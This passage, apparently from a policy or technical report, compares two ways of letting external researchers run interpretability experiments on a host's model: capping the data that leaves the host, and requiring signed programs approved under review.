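| 1. Train a linear probe | Yes; only the trained probe leaves | Yes; one signed program can train many probes |
| 2. Patch or steer activations | Yes | Planned studies; exploration only on less sensitive models |
| 3. Train a sparse autoencoder | Yes, if the data and the result stay at the host | Yes, but each new training method or kernel needs a signature |
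| 4. Search for inputs using gradients | Yes | Yes, with one signed program |
| 5. Inspect weight matrices | Yes | Yes, one signed program at a time |

Used alone, the cap on outgoing data permits all five experiments, including interactive work, but it leaves only one barrier between hostile code and the outside world. It also doesn't prevent tampering, so each visitor would need a separate copy of the model, reloaded for every session. A host could provide this for a handful of people at a time, but probably not for 200.

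Signed programs can still be flexible if they work like the reusable templates a host might approve under human review. A researcher could then change the texts, layers and vectors without needing a new signature.

A cap restricts only how much data leaves, so a researcher can read every matrix in the model and try any calculation on it. Most other arrangements rule out this kind of weight inspection. A complete 100 MB matrix would use only about 2.5% of the month's shared budget, so the host could release one occasionally if it kept count.
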